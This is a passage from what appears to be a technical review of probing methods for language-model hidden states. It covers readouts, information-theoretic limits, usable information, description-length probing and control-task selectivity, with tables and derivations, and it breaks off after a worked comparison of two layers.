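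They collect the hidden states of a text at one layer in a matrix $X$ with one row per token. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The largest singular value of the matrix, $\sigma_1$, then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

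Dividing by the total, $M + R$, gives a lower bound on the share of the matrix that lies along a single direction. For example, if the first vector has length 1,000 and 100 other vectors each have length 1, then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 100. Even with $\alpha = 0$, at least 99.99% of the total lies along one direction.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the start token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation then did not form, no head used the start token as a sink, and the entropy of the hidden states, which falls as they become more compressed, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

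One paper proposes that decoder-only models mix information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of layers, compress it until about 85% of the way through the model, and then refine it for next-token prediction. In its probing runs, performance on classification and embedding tasks peaked at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75, within the compressed range. The paper suggests that compression helps by discarding irrelevant detail.

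The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence that massive activations cause compression. The compressed range covers about 65% of the network, so many peaks would fall inside it by chance. The bound also follows from the length of one row of the matrix and would hold even if the other tokens' vectors were not compressed, so a probe that reads only those tokens might not be affected. In the intervention on Llama 3, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, attention and vector length, but not whether the probe's peak moved, which would test more directly whether compression determines where meaning is easiest to read.

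### Readouts for whole sentences

A probe for the sentiment or topic of a sentence needs one vector for the whole sentence. Mean pooling averages the token vectors. A classification-token readout uses only the vector of the special token at the start of an encoder's input, and a last-token readout uses only the vector of the final token.

These readouts start with different amounts of information about the text. At layer 0, the classification token has the same vector for every text, so a probe that reads it can do no better than chance. The probe's accuracy can rise only in later layers, after attention has brought information from other tokens into that vector. The mean of the token vectors, by contrast, already reflects which words the text contains. For a review containing "terrible", this may be enough to predict the sentiment, so mean pooling can do well from the first layers.

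The readout can change a result even at a single layer. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, trained two small encoders and compared how well probes could recover a text's meaning and its individual words. On a paraphrase task with one of the encoders, the meaning probe scored 0.031 higher than the word probe when the readout took the maximum of each dimension across tokens, but 0.008 lower when the readout weighted tokens by attention.

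In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of readouts across layers. They tested 25 models on 13 datasets covering text classification, judgements about sentence pairs, sentence similarity and multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model, dataset, readout and type of probe, they averaged the scores over three random seeds and recorded the peak layer. They sorted the resulting 617 peaks by whether each fell in the first, middle or last third of the network.

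| Readout | Peaks | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Classification token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Sentence-pair readout | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

The table makes the comparison between readouts look cleaner than it was. Batra and colleagues used mean pooling only for text classification, so some of mean pooling's early peaks could result from the task. Their other tables show that the readout clearly matters even when the task is the same. Within text classification, 88 of 144 peaks fell in the first third with mean pooling, but only 33 of 143 did with the other two readouts. At least 22 of those 33 came from the last-token readout, which leaves at most 11 early peaks out of 107 for the classification token.

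Mean pooling was also more accurate in matched comparisons on text classification. Its best layer outperformed the classification token's best layer by an average of 8.3 percentage points and the last token's by 29.4 points. So the classification token's late peak reflects when the information reached that token, since it was already available in the other tokens earlier in the network.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Models of the T5 type have an encoder and a decoder and learn to restore missing stretches of text. Changing the readout from mean pooling to the last token did not visibly move their peak. With each readout, the peak was in the first third in all 18 classification runs, at a median relative depth of 0.08.

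Contrastive sentence encoders, which are further trained to move the vectors of texts with similar meanings closer together, showed the opposite. With mean pooling, 11 of 12 peaks on text classification were in the first third of the layers, at a median depth of 0.08. With the last token, 4 of 12 were in the first third, and the median depth was 0.83. The same models appear to represent a text's content near the input or near the output, depending on which tokens the researcher reads.

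The differences in score were smaller than the move in the peak suggests. In 8 of the 12 last-token runs, some layer in the first third scored within one percentage point of the best layer. The profile was nearly flat, so a small difference put the peak near the output. Each readout also had only 12 runs, and many of them shared a model or a dataset, so the results are not independent.

Batra and colleagues offer much less evidence about decoder-only models. They tested four, with 70 million to about 500 million parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions. They did not test the standard masked encoders on these questions. Their median peak depths, 0.54 for decoder-only models and 0.73 for encoders, therefore come from different tasks, and comparing them reveals little about architecture.

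Half of the 48 peaks for decoder-only models also come from a "CLS token" readout, although these models have no such token and Batra and colleagues describe the readout as one for BERT-style encoders. If the readout took the first token, the causal mask would keep the vector from containing any information about the rest of the question or the answers. The probe would then score at about chance at every layer, and the peak's location would be due to noise. The results look much like this. All 24 profiles came within one percentage point of their best score in the first third of the network, and the best layer beat the last by only 0.5 points on average. Batra and colleagues interpret this as a sign that useful information forms early, but a readout that captured no useful information would give the same flat profile.

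## What it means for information to be at a layer

Saying that a property is "at" layer 12 suggests that layer 12 contains information about it that other layers lack. Information theory strictly limits when this can be true, because each layer computes its output entirely from the output of the layer below.

### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. For a property $T$ and a representation $R$, this is

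$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words in a list are concrete and half are abstract, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A representation that settles the question for every word has 1 bit of information about it.

The data-processing inequality states that no function $c$ can increase mutual information:

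$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R)).$$

Let $S$ be the input text and $X_\ell$ the hidden states of all its tokens at layer $\ell$. Since each layer is a fixed function of the one below, the inequality applies at every step:

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;X_0) \ge I(T;X_1) \ge \dots \ge I(T;X_L).$$

The model's weights contain a great deal of knowledge about language, but they are the same for every text, so they are part of the fixed function that computes each layer from the one before and can't add information about a particular text. The mutual information between a property and the full set of hidden states can therefore only stay level or fall from one layer to the next, so a probe score that rises from layer 0 to the middle of the network can't be measuring it.

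If the mapping from texts to hidden states is invertible, it can't even fall. Let $g$ be the function that recovers the text from $X_\ell$. Then

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;X_\ell) \ge I(T;g(X_\ell)) = I(T;S),$$

so every term is equal and the layer profile of mutual information is a flat line. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT is invertible in this sense. Their reason was that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences should almost never receive the same one.

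Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. A probe's cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, its average surprise at the correct answers, is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. But a perfect probe would recover the text from any layer and label it as well as the text allows. They wrote that such a probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

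### Decoder-only models almost surely preserve their input

The weak point in 2020 was the assumption of invertibility. Many steps in a transformer, such as normalisation, can map different inputs to the same output, and training might have given different sentences the same representation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens in decoder-only models. "Injective" means that different inputs always have different outputs.

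Their theorem concerns the last token's hidden state at the final layer, $r(s;\theta)$, for a text $s$ and weights $\theta$. Take two different texts and consider the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2 .$$

If the model's components are all real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), then so is $h$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in such a set. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues describe one setting of the weights that separates the two texts. For example, one attention head can copy the first token where the texts differ into the last position. Randomly initialised weights therefore separate every pair of texts with probability one. Nikolaou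 and colleagues also show that a step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero, so the result holds after any finite number of training steps.

The last token's final state is a function of all the hidden states at any earlier layer, so those states must also identify the text. This gives the flat line for decoder-only models without the assumption that Pimentel and colleagues needed, but not for BERT, because the proof covers only models with a causal mask.

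The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer they tested. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from the hidden states of a single layer. It works from left to right, running candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed hidden state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 texts, each 20 tokens long.

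This falls far short of showing that a probe could do the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states of the closest pair of texts were just 0.001 apart at the first layer. The theorem guarantees only that the distance is above zero. The recovery algorithm also has access to the model and can check its guesses, whereas a probe has to generalise from a few thousand labelled vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. For the full set of hidden states, this follows from the theorem, so differences between layers must be differences in how easily a probe can read the property.

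### When one vector does gain information

Most probes take one vector per word or text as input, and a single vector can gain information with depth. For example, BERT's vector for "bat" can reflect whether the bat flew or broke only after attention has mixed in information from the other tokens. The inequality still holds, because this information was already in the other tokens' hidden states.

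The readout can also discard information. In a model that doesn't add position information at layer 0, the mean of the token vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". At later layers the two means can differ, so a probe for who bit whom could find information there that the layer-0 mean lacks.

These exceptions mainly concern the first layers. Once attention has brought the context into a token's vector, the theory doesn't imply that the next ten layers will contain more or less of it. Information arriving late therefore only partly explains the late peaks that Batra and colleagues found for the classification token. That token can attend to the whole text from layer 1, so a peak near the output also requires the information to become easier to read in later layers.

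The same distinction arose when Pimentel and colleagues compared how well BERT's hidden states and fastText vectors, which depend only on the word, not its context, predict parts of speech in 11 languages. Under their assumptions, a hidden state identifies its word, so it must contain at least as much information as the fastText vector. Yet the estimated gain from using hidden states instead was negative in six languages, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. They had trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best, but even those failed to extract some of the information. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data, and called for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

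### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) offer such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. One of their examples is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power can decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, but it is useless to anyone else. Their measure therefore depends on what the reader can compute.

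They represent the reader as a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a set of functions that the reader may use to turn an input $x$ into a probability distribution over the property $y$. Each reader must also be free to ignore the input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any function in the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

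The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces this uncertainty, compared with seeing nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear functions that predict the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed variance, usable information equals the best achievable $R^2$ times the variance of the property. Tikhomirova and Wulff's layer profiles are therefore estimates of linear usable information, apart from the effects of the ridge penalty and the limited number of words.

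Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose a hidden state consists of two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a linear probe is trained to predict their product, $y = ab$. Its $R^2$ is 0, because neither number is correlated with the product. If the next layer turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, ab)$, a linear probe for $y$ there has an $R^2$ of 1. This step loses no information, since multiplying the two new numbers recovers $b$, but the $R^2$ of a linear probe for $b$ falls from 1 to 0. A researcher using linear probes would see $y$ emerge and $b$ vanish, although both layers fully determine both properties.

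Xu and colleagues describe such increases as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information, so the inequality still holds for mutual information.

A claim about location is incomplete until it specifies a predictive family. "Concreteness peaks at layer 12" has to mean that a particular set of functions, such as linear ones, predicts concreteness best from layer 12. Two researchers who use different families can find different peaks without either making a mistake.

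### Counting the cost of learning

A probe's final accuracy doesn't measure how much work it took to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this work by treating probing as data compression. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she has to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to learn from the hidden states, the shorter her message can be.

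In a variational code, Alice sends the probe as well as the labels it fails to predict. The number of bits needed to send the probe is the divergence between the distribution of its trained weights and a distribution that she and Bob agreed on beforehand, so a probe that needs many precisely tuned weights takes many bits. In an online code, she sends only the labels, in blocks. After each block, she and Bob both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and she uses it to encode the next block. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that online codes tend to give much tighter estimates of the description length.

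Suppose there are $C$ possible labels and Alice sends them in blocks $B_1, \dots, B_n$. By the formula in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), the length of the online code is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 C + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{j \in B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{k-1}(j)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{k-1}(j)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of item $j$ after training on the first $k-1$ blocks.

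Suppose 16 words are each labeled concrete or abstract, and the blocks end at words 4, 8 and 16. No probe has been trained yet for the first four labels, so they take 1 bit each. At layer A, a probe trained on those four words gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next four, which take $4 \times 0.322 = 1.29$ bits. Training on all eight words raises the probability to 0.9, so the last eight labels take $8 \times 0.152 = 1.22$ bits. The total is 6.5 bits, compared with 16 bits without a probe.

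At layer B, the probe is still at chance after four training words, so the second block takes 4 bits. After eight words it matches layer A's probe, and the last block again takes 1.22 bits. The total is 9.2 bits. The two layers would score the same on an ordinary test after eight training words, but the code is 2.7 bits shorter at layer A because its probe needed fewer training words.

With more data, this difference per word almost disappears. If Alice has another 1,000 words to send and both probes continue to assign a probability of 0.9, both codes grow by 152 bits and the total gap stays at 2.7 bits. Description length measures effort better than accuracy does, and researchers have used it to compare layers in BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. But it still depends on the type of probe, how it is trained, and where the blocks end, so it doesn't provide a location that is independent of the probe.

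### Linear and non-linear probes on the same layers

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, show how much the choice of probe family matters. They trained two probes at each layer of 25 models: a linear probe with a ridge penalty, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The probes had to identify a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural). Each word appeared in a full sentence, and if the tokeniser split the word, Li and Subramani used the vector of its last piece.

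The table gives the share of lemmas that each probe identified correctly in English, at five relative depths.

| Model | Probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | linear | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| BERT-Base | MLP | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.808 | 0.719 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3-8B | linear | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| Llama-3-8B | MLP | 0.863 | 0.808 | 0.857 | 0.840 | 0.568 |
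| Qwen2.5-1.5B | linear | 0.845 | 0.799 | 0.610 | 0.654 | 0.599 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MLP | 0.792 | 0.959 | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.731 |
| Pythia-6.9B | linear | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| Pythia-6.9B | MLP | 0.976 | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.683 | 0.655 |

In BERT-Base, the linear probe's score falls by 0.35 between the first and last depths, and the MLP's falls by 0.28. Some of the apparent loss of lemma information is therefore a change of format that the MLP can partly undo. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of the five depths also depends on the probe. The linear probe does best at 0% and the MLP at 25%. The best depth differs between the two probes in 4 of the 19 models that Li and Subramani evaluated in English, and all 4 are decoder-only.

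The MLP's advantage doesn't last to the end of the network. At 75% depth, it beats the linear probe in 14 of the 16 English decoder-only models, all except Pythia-6.9B and its instruction-tuned version. At the last layer, it does worse than the linear probe in 13 of the 16. Averaged over these models, the linear probe's score falls from 0.89 at the first depth to 0.76 at 75% and 0.70 at the last layer, while the MLP's falls from 0.89 to 0.80 and then 0.58.

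This MLP can lose to the linear probe, even though it is more flexible, because it can't do everything the linear probe can. It has to pass everything through 64 units, while the linear probe can use every dimension of the hidden state, and English has far more than 64 lemmas. The inflection results fit this explanation, since there are few inflectional categories and the two probes score almost the same at Llama-3-8B's last layer (0.962 and 0.958). But the 64-unit limit can't be the whole explanation, because the MLP had the same limit at 75% depth, where it usually won. Training problems probably contributed too. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP identified 7.5% of lemmas at the last layer and the linear probe 53%, a gap that is hard to explain by the number of units.

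The linear probe can read inflection in English at all five depths of all 19 models, with accuracy between 0.897 and 0.982. The MLP probe's accuracy is mostly just as flat across depths, apart from low scores at the first depth of the two Qwen2.5-1.5B models and at the last layer of GPT-2 Small. This flatness gives little reason to assign inflection to any particular layer.

The MLP's higher accuracy on lemmas isn't clear evidence of better access to them either. It also did better on arbitrary labels, and Li and Subramani attribute part of its advantage to memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising probes for memorisation, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

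The results in other languages include a case where the vector does gain information. In Russian, the linear probe identified 31.5% of lemmas at the first depth of both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. A quarter of the way up, it identified 89.6% and 96.0%, respectively. The likely reason is that the tokeniser splits many Russian words, and the vector of the last piece contains nothing about the earlier pieces until attention adds that information after layer 0. The identical starting scores support this explanation, because they suggest that the probe could initially use only the identity of the last piece.

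### Whether linear probes have a special status

Defenders of linear probes can reply that linear accessibility is a fact about the model. Every attention head and feed-forward network starts by multiplying the normalised hidden state by fixed matrices. If a linear probe can read concreteness as $w \cdot h$, a single row of one of these matrices could too. The linear family is therefore less arbitrary than an MLP with 64 units. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point, writing that simple probes may reveal whether information has a structure that later users of the vectors can easily exploit.

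This is a good reason to report linear profiles, but it doesn't make a linear peak the place where the model has the property available. Attention and feed-forward networks only begin with a linear map. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a linear probe can't read the product at the first layer, but a feed-forward network with two hidden units can compute it as

$$ab = \max(0, a+b) + \max(0, -a-b) - 1.$$

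A real feed-forward network has thousands of hidden units, so a property with a linear $R^2$ of zero may be only one computational step from being usable. It may become linearly readable one layer after the model first uses it.

The probe's direction $w$ also comes from the researcher's labels. A row of one of the model's matrices could read this direction, but that doesn't show that any row does. The ridge penalty also makes a property harder for the probe to read when the vector's component along the relevant direction is small compared with the rest of the vector, whereas the model's own matrices could adapt to that scale during training.

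Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that limiting a probe to simple functions helps measure how hard a task is to learn from the vectors, but can't establish what kind of linguistic structure the vectors contain. They showed that a token's hidden state contains a good deal of information about which words are next to it. A probe for parts of speech could use this to learn that a word after "the" is often a noun, even if the model has no representation of nouns.

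The objection applies to word ratings too. If a probe for age of acquisition relies on word frequency, it scores highest at the layer where frequency is easiest to read. The score is correct, but it would be wrong to call that layer the location of age of acquisition. Given this objection, comparisons between layers describe only how well one kind of function predicts the labels from each layer.

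### Conditioning on the word itself

One way to narrow down what a score reflects is to measure only what the hidden state adds to something simpler. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Conditional probing*. For a baseline $B$, such as the word's layer-0 vector, the conditional usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R).$$

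In conditional probing, the researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues instead subtracted the score of a fastText baseline from the hidden state's score. Subtraction penalises a hidden state that represents context well but preserves the word's identity poorly. Conditional probing avoids this penalty because the second probe also receives the baseline.

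Conditioning on a word's context-free layer-0 vector can change the layer at which probing finds the most information. Suppose that this vector alone leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the word's part of speech. Layer 3 alone leaves 0.20 bits and layer 9 alone leaves 0.30, so ordinary probing puts the peak at layer 3. With the layer-0 vector added, layer 3 leaves 0.15 bits and layer 9 leaves 0.10. Conditional probing therefore puts the peak at layer 9, because layer 9 adds more to what the layer-0 vector already provides. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the context-free vector in their experiments, they likewise found that part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested.

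## Control tasks, shuffled labels and untrained models

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its score may reflect its own training. Researchers estimate this part by training the probe on arbitrary labels or on hidden states from a model with random weights. These controls can change which layer looks best. Under the control Tikhomirova and Wulff used, one layer can score higher than another even when the property is equally predictable from both.

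### A random label for every word

Suppose a model's vectors separate nouns from other words but do not separate verbs from adjectives. If the vectors also identify individual words, a probe can learn from its training examples that "bring" is a verb and "green" is an adjective. The probe will then tell all three classes apart, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does too. The Stanford NLP Group's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates this problem with a toy language.

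In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise words. For part-of-speech tagging, they started from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences labelled with 45 tags. They drew one tag at random for each distinct word, roughly in proportion to how often each tag appears in the real data, and applied it to every occurrence of the word. If "run" got the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in both "a long run" and "they run".

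They then trained the same type of probe on the same hidden states to predict these random tags. No language model can have learned the tags in advance, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of test tokens whose words also occur in the training sentences, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

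$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}} .$$

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. ELMo computes a context-free vector for each word from its letters, then passes the vectors through two recurrent layers that process the sentence word by word in both directions. On the first recurrent layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units tagged 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. The MLP's small lead on the real task could therefore come from its much greater capacity to memorise.

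Dropout, a common way to restrain probes at the time, did not help. It switches off random parts of the network during training, but the MLP still got 93.4% of the random tags right. A much smaller hidden layer worked better, lowering accuracy on the control task to 80.6% while accuracy on the real task stayed at 97.2%.

The control also changed the comparison between layers. The next table includes a baseline in which ELMo's context-free vectors pass through a recurrent layer with random weights. The control accuracies for the second layer and the baseline are derived from the other two columns.

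| Vectors | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Random recurrent layer | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Random recurrent layer | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

Both probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Several earlier studies had found the first layer better for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's alternative explanation is that layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify words more easily there and use them to guess the tag. The Stanford NLP Group post says the result "merely reopens the question".

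The reversal is less general than Hewitt and Liang suggest. They say layer 2 is consistently more selective across all probes, including those for a second task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control for this task randomly assigns each word a rule, which is to always pick itself, the first word or the last word. With an MLP, the reversal appears again, with layer 1 more accurate (92.5 against 89.5) and layer 2 more selective (1.4 against −1.0). With a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words using a single weight matrix, layer 1 is both more accurate (89.7 against 84.5) and more selective (6.7 against 6.2).

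Li and Subramani report selectivity for more recent models, and here too it is higher in late layers. The table shows their selectivity scores for German inflection at five relative depths. Goldfish German is a small decoder-only model trained on German, and mT5 is a multilingual encoder-decoder model.

| Model | Probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish German | linear | 0.418 | 0.503 | 0.593 | 0.622 | 0.645 |
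| Goldfish German | MLP | 0.229 | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.523 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | linear | 0.289 | 0.446 | 0.577 | 0.582 | 0.599 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MLP | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.457 | 0.492 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | linear | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.546 | 0.574 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MLP | 0.288 | 0.214 | 0.455 | 0.493 | 0.596 |
| mT5-Base | linear | 0.251 | 0.371 | 0.494 | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| mT5-Base | MLP | 0.160 | 0.253 | 0.405 | 0.475 | 0.462 |

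In the three decoder-only models, selectivity is highest at the last layer with both probes. In English, the linear probe's accuracy on inflection hardly changed with depth. If the same is true in German, most of the rise in selectivity comes from lower scores on the arbitrary labels, because a vector's word is harder to identify in later layers. A researcher using only selectivity would place inflection near the output, while one using only accuracy might find no clear location.

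For German lemmas, the linear probe's selectivity stays between −0.001 and 0.113 at every depth of the Goldfish and Qwen models. These low values do not show that the models lack information about lemmas. Predicting a lemma mostly means recognising the word, and a probe that recognises the word can also memorise an arbitrary label for it.

The same difficulty affects probes for word meaning. A concreteness rating is fixed for each word, just like a label in a control task. If the same words appear in training and test sentences, a probe could memorise either kind of label, and subtracting the control-task score from the concreteness score could remove much of what the researcher wanted to measure.

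### Whether memorising should count against a probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity as a criterion for choosing probes. Selectivity is higher when a probe scores lower on random labels, so using it favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

They also object to how the control task is built. In English, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control gives it one tag everywhere, so the probe never has to use context. A lookup table with no trained weights solves such a task almost perfectly by returning the memorised tag for each known word and the most common tag for any other. If 3% of the test tokens are new words and the most common tag covers 15% of tokens, the table is right about $1 - 0.03 \times 0.85 = 97.5\%$ of the time.

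The two groups draw opposite conclusions from the same errors. Hewitt and Liang found that the MLP often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that it had combined separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name, and they took this as an example of how a less selective probe can misrepresent the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probes made fewer errors overall, so a simpler probe would mislead the researcher more often.

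Hewitt and Liang disagree with Pimentel and colleagues about ELMo's layers in the same way. With the MLP probe, ELMo's second layer scores 97.0% and the random recurrent layer 97.1%, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the second layer has learned anything about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang use selectivity to show that the probe must rely on something other than word identity in the trained layer. Pimentel and colleagues would use a stronger probe instead. They think the trained layer's advantage with the linear probe shows at most that the information is more accessible there.

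Probes do rely on memorisation in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared a linear probe with a Gaussian probe, which assumes that the vectors for each label follow a normal distribution. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT. The Gaussian probe was generally more accurate, but the linear probe was more selective in every combination once both had enough dimensions. The Gaussian probe did especially well on parts of speech, where many of the words are pronouns, determiners and other function words that a probe can memorise.

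Pimentel and colleagues make a good case against choosing a probe by its selectivity. Control accuracy is worth reporting because it measures how easily a probe can identify words at each layer. Subtracting it from accuracy on the real task is harder to justify. The linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags and 97.2% on real ones, but memorisation didn't necessarily contribute 71.2 points to the second score, since the probe may not have needed memorised words to predict the real tags. Layer 2's lead of 5.4 points in selectivity therefore does not necessarily outweigh layer 1's lead of 0.6 points in accuracy.

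### Shuffled ratings and words the probe has not seen

Tikhomirova and Wulff cite Hewitt and Liang and use the same name, selectivity, but their control measures something else. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, most test words also occurred in the training sentences, so memorising their tags helped the probe. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's 58-property experiment, each word is a single data point, and the held-out words never occur in training. Memorising the shuffled rating of "brick" therefore doesn't help a probe predict the shuffled rating of "justice".

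Such a probe does best by predicting the average rating for every new word, which gives an $R^2$ of about 0. Any other pattern it finds in the shuffled ratings is noise and makes its predictions worse. The control $R^2$ is therefore zero or negative on average, which fits the range of −0.58 to −0.01 in this experiment. All of these scores are below zero, although Tikhomirova and Wulff justify the control partly by the risk that a probe might do better than chance on shuffled labels.

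Hewitt and Liang's selectivity can never exceed the real accuracy, but Tikhomirova and Wulff's is always higher than the raw $R^2$. The gap between their selectivity and the raw $R^2$ is largest at layers where the probe overfits most to noise in the training words.

An original calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how this can change the order of layers. It uses ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without a penalty. Let the ratings have a variance of 1, and let $\rho$ be the share of this variance that the best linear function of the hidden state could predict with unlimited training data. The rest, $1-\rho$, is noise as far as a linear probe is concerned. With limited training data, the probe fits some of this noise, which adds an error of $(1-\rho)v$ to its predictions for new words. The factor $v$ depends on the number of dimensions and the number of training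 words. On average, the observed score is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{obs}} = 1 - (1-\rho) - (1-\rho)v = \rho - (1-\rho)v .$$

Shuffling breaks the link between words and ratings, so $\rho$ becomes 0 and the control score is $R^2_{\mathrm{rand}} = -v$. Selectivity is then

$$R^2_{\mathrm{sel}} = \rho - (1-\rho)v + v = \rho(1+v) .$$

To find $v$, let $X$ hold the hidden states of the $n$ training words, with one row per word and $d$ dimensions. The errors in the fitted weights have a covariance of $(1-\rho)(X^\top X)^{-1}$. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$. Leaving out the small error in the constant term, the added error for a new word is

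$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\Sigma^{-1})}{n-d-1} = (1-\rho)\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{d}{n-d-1} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of effective dimensions, the independent directions in which the hidden states vary. A layer whose vectors contain 1,024 numbers may have far fewer effective dimensions if those numbers are strongly related. The next table compares two such layers, using 3,200 training words as in the experiment and the same $\rho$ for both.

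| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensions $d$ | 1,024 | 300 |
| Predictable share $\rho$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Raw $R^2$ | 0.265 | 0.448 |
| $R^2$ on shuffled ratings | −0.471 | −0.103 |
| Selectivity | 0.735 | 0.552 |

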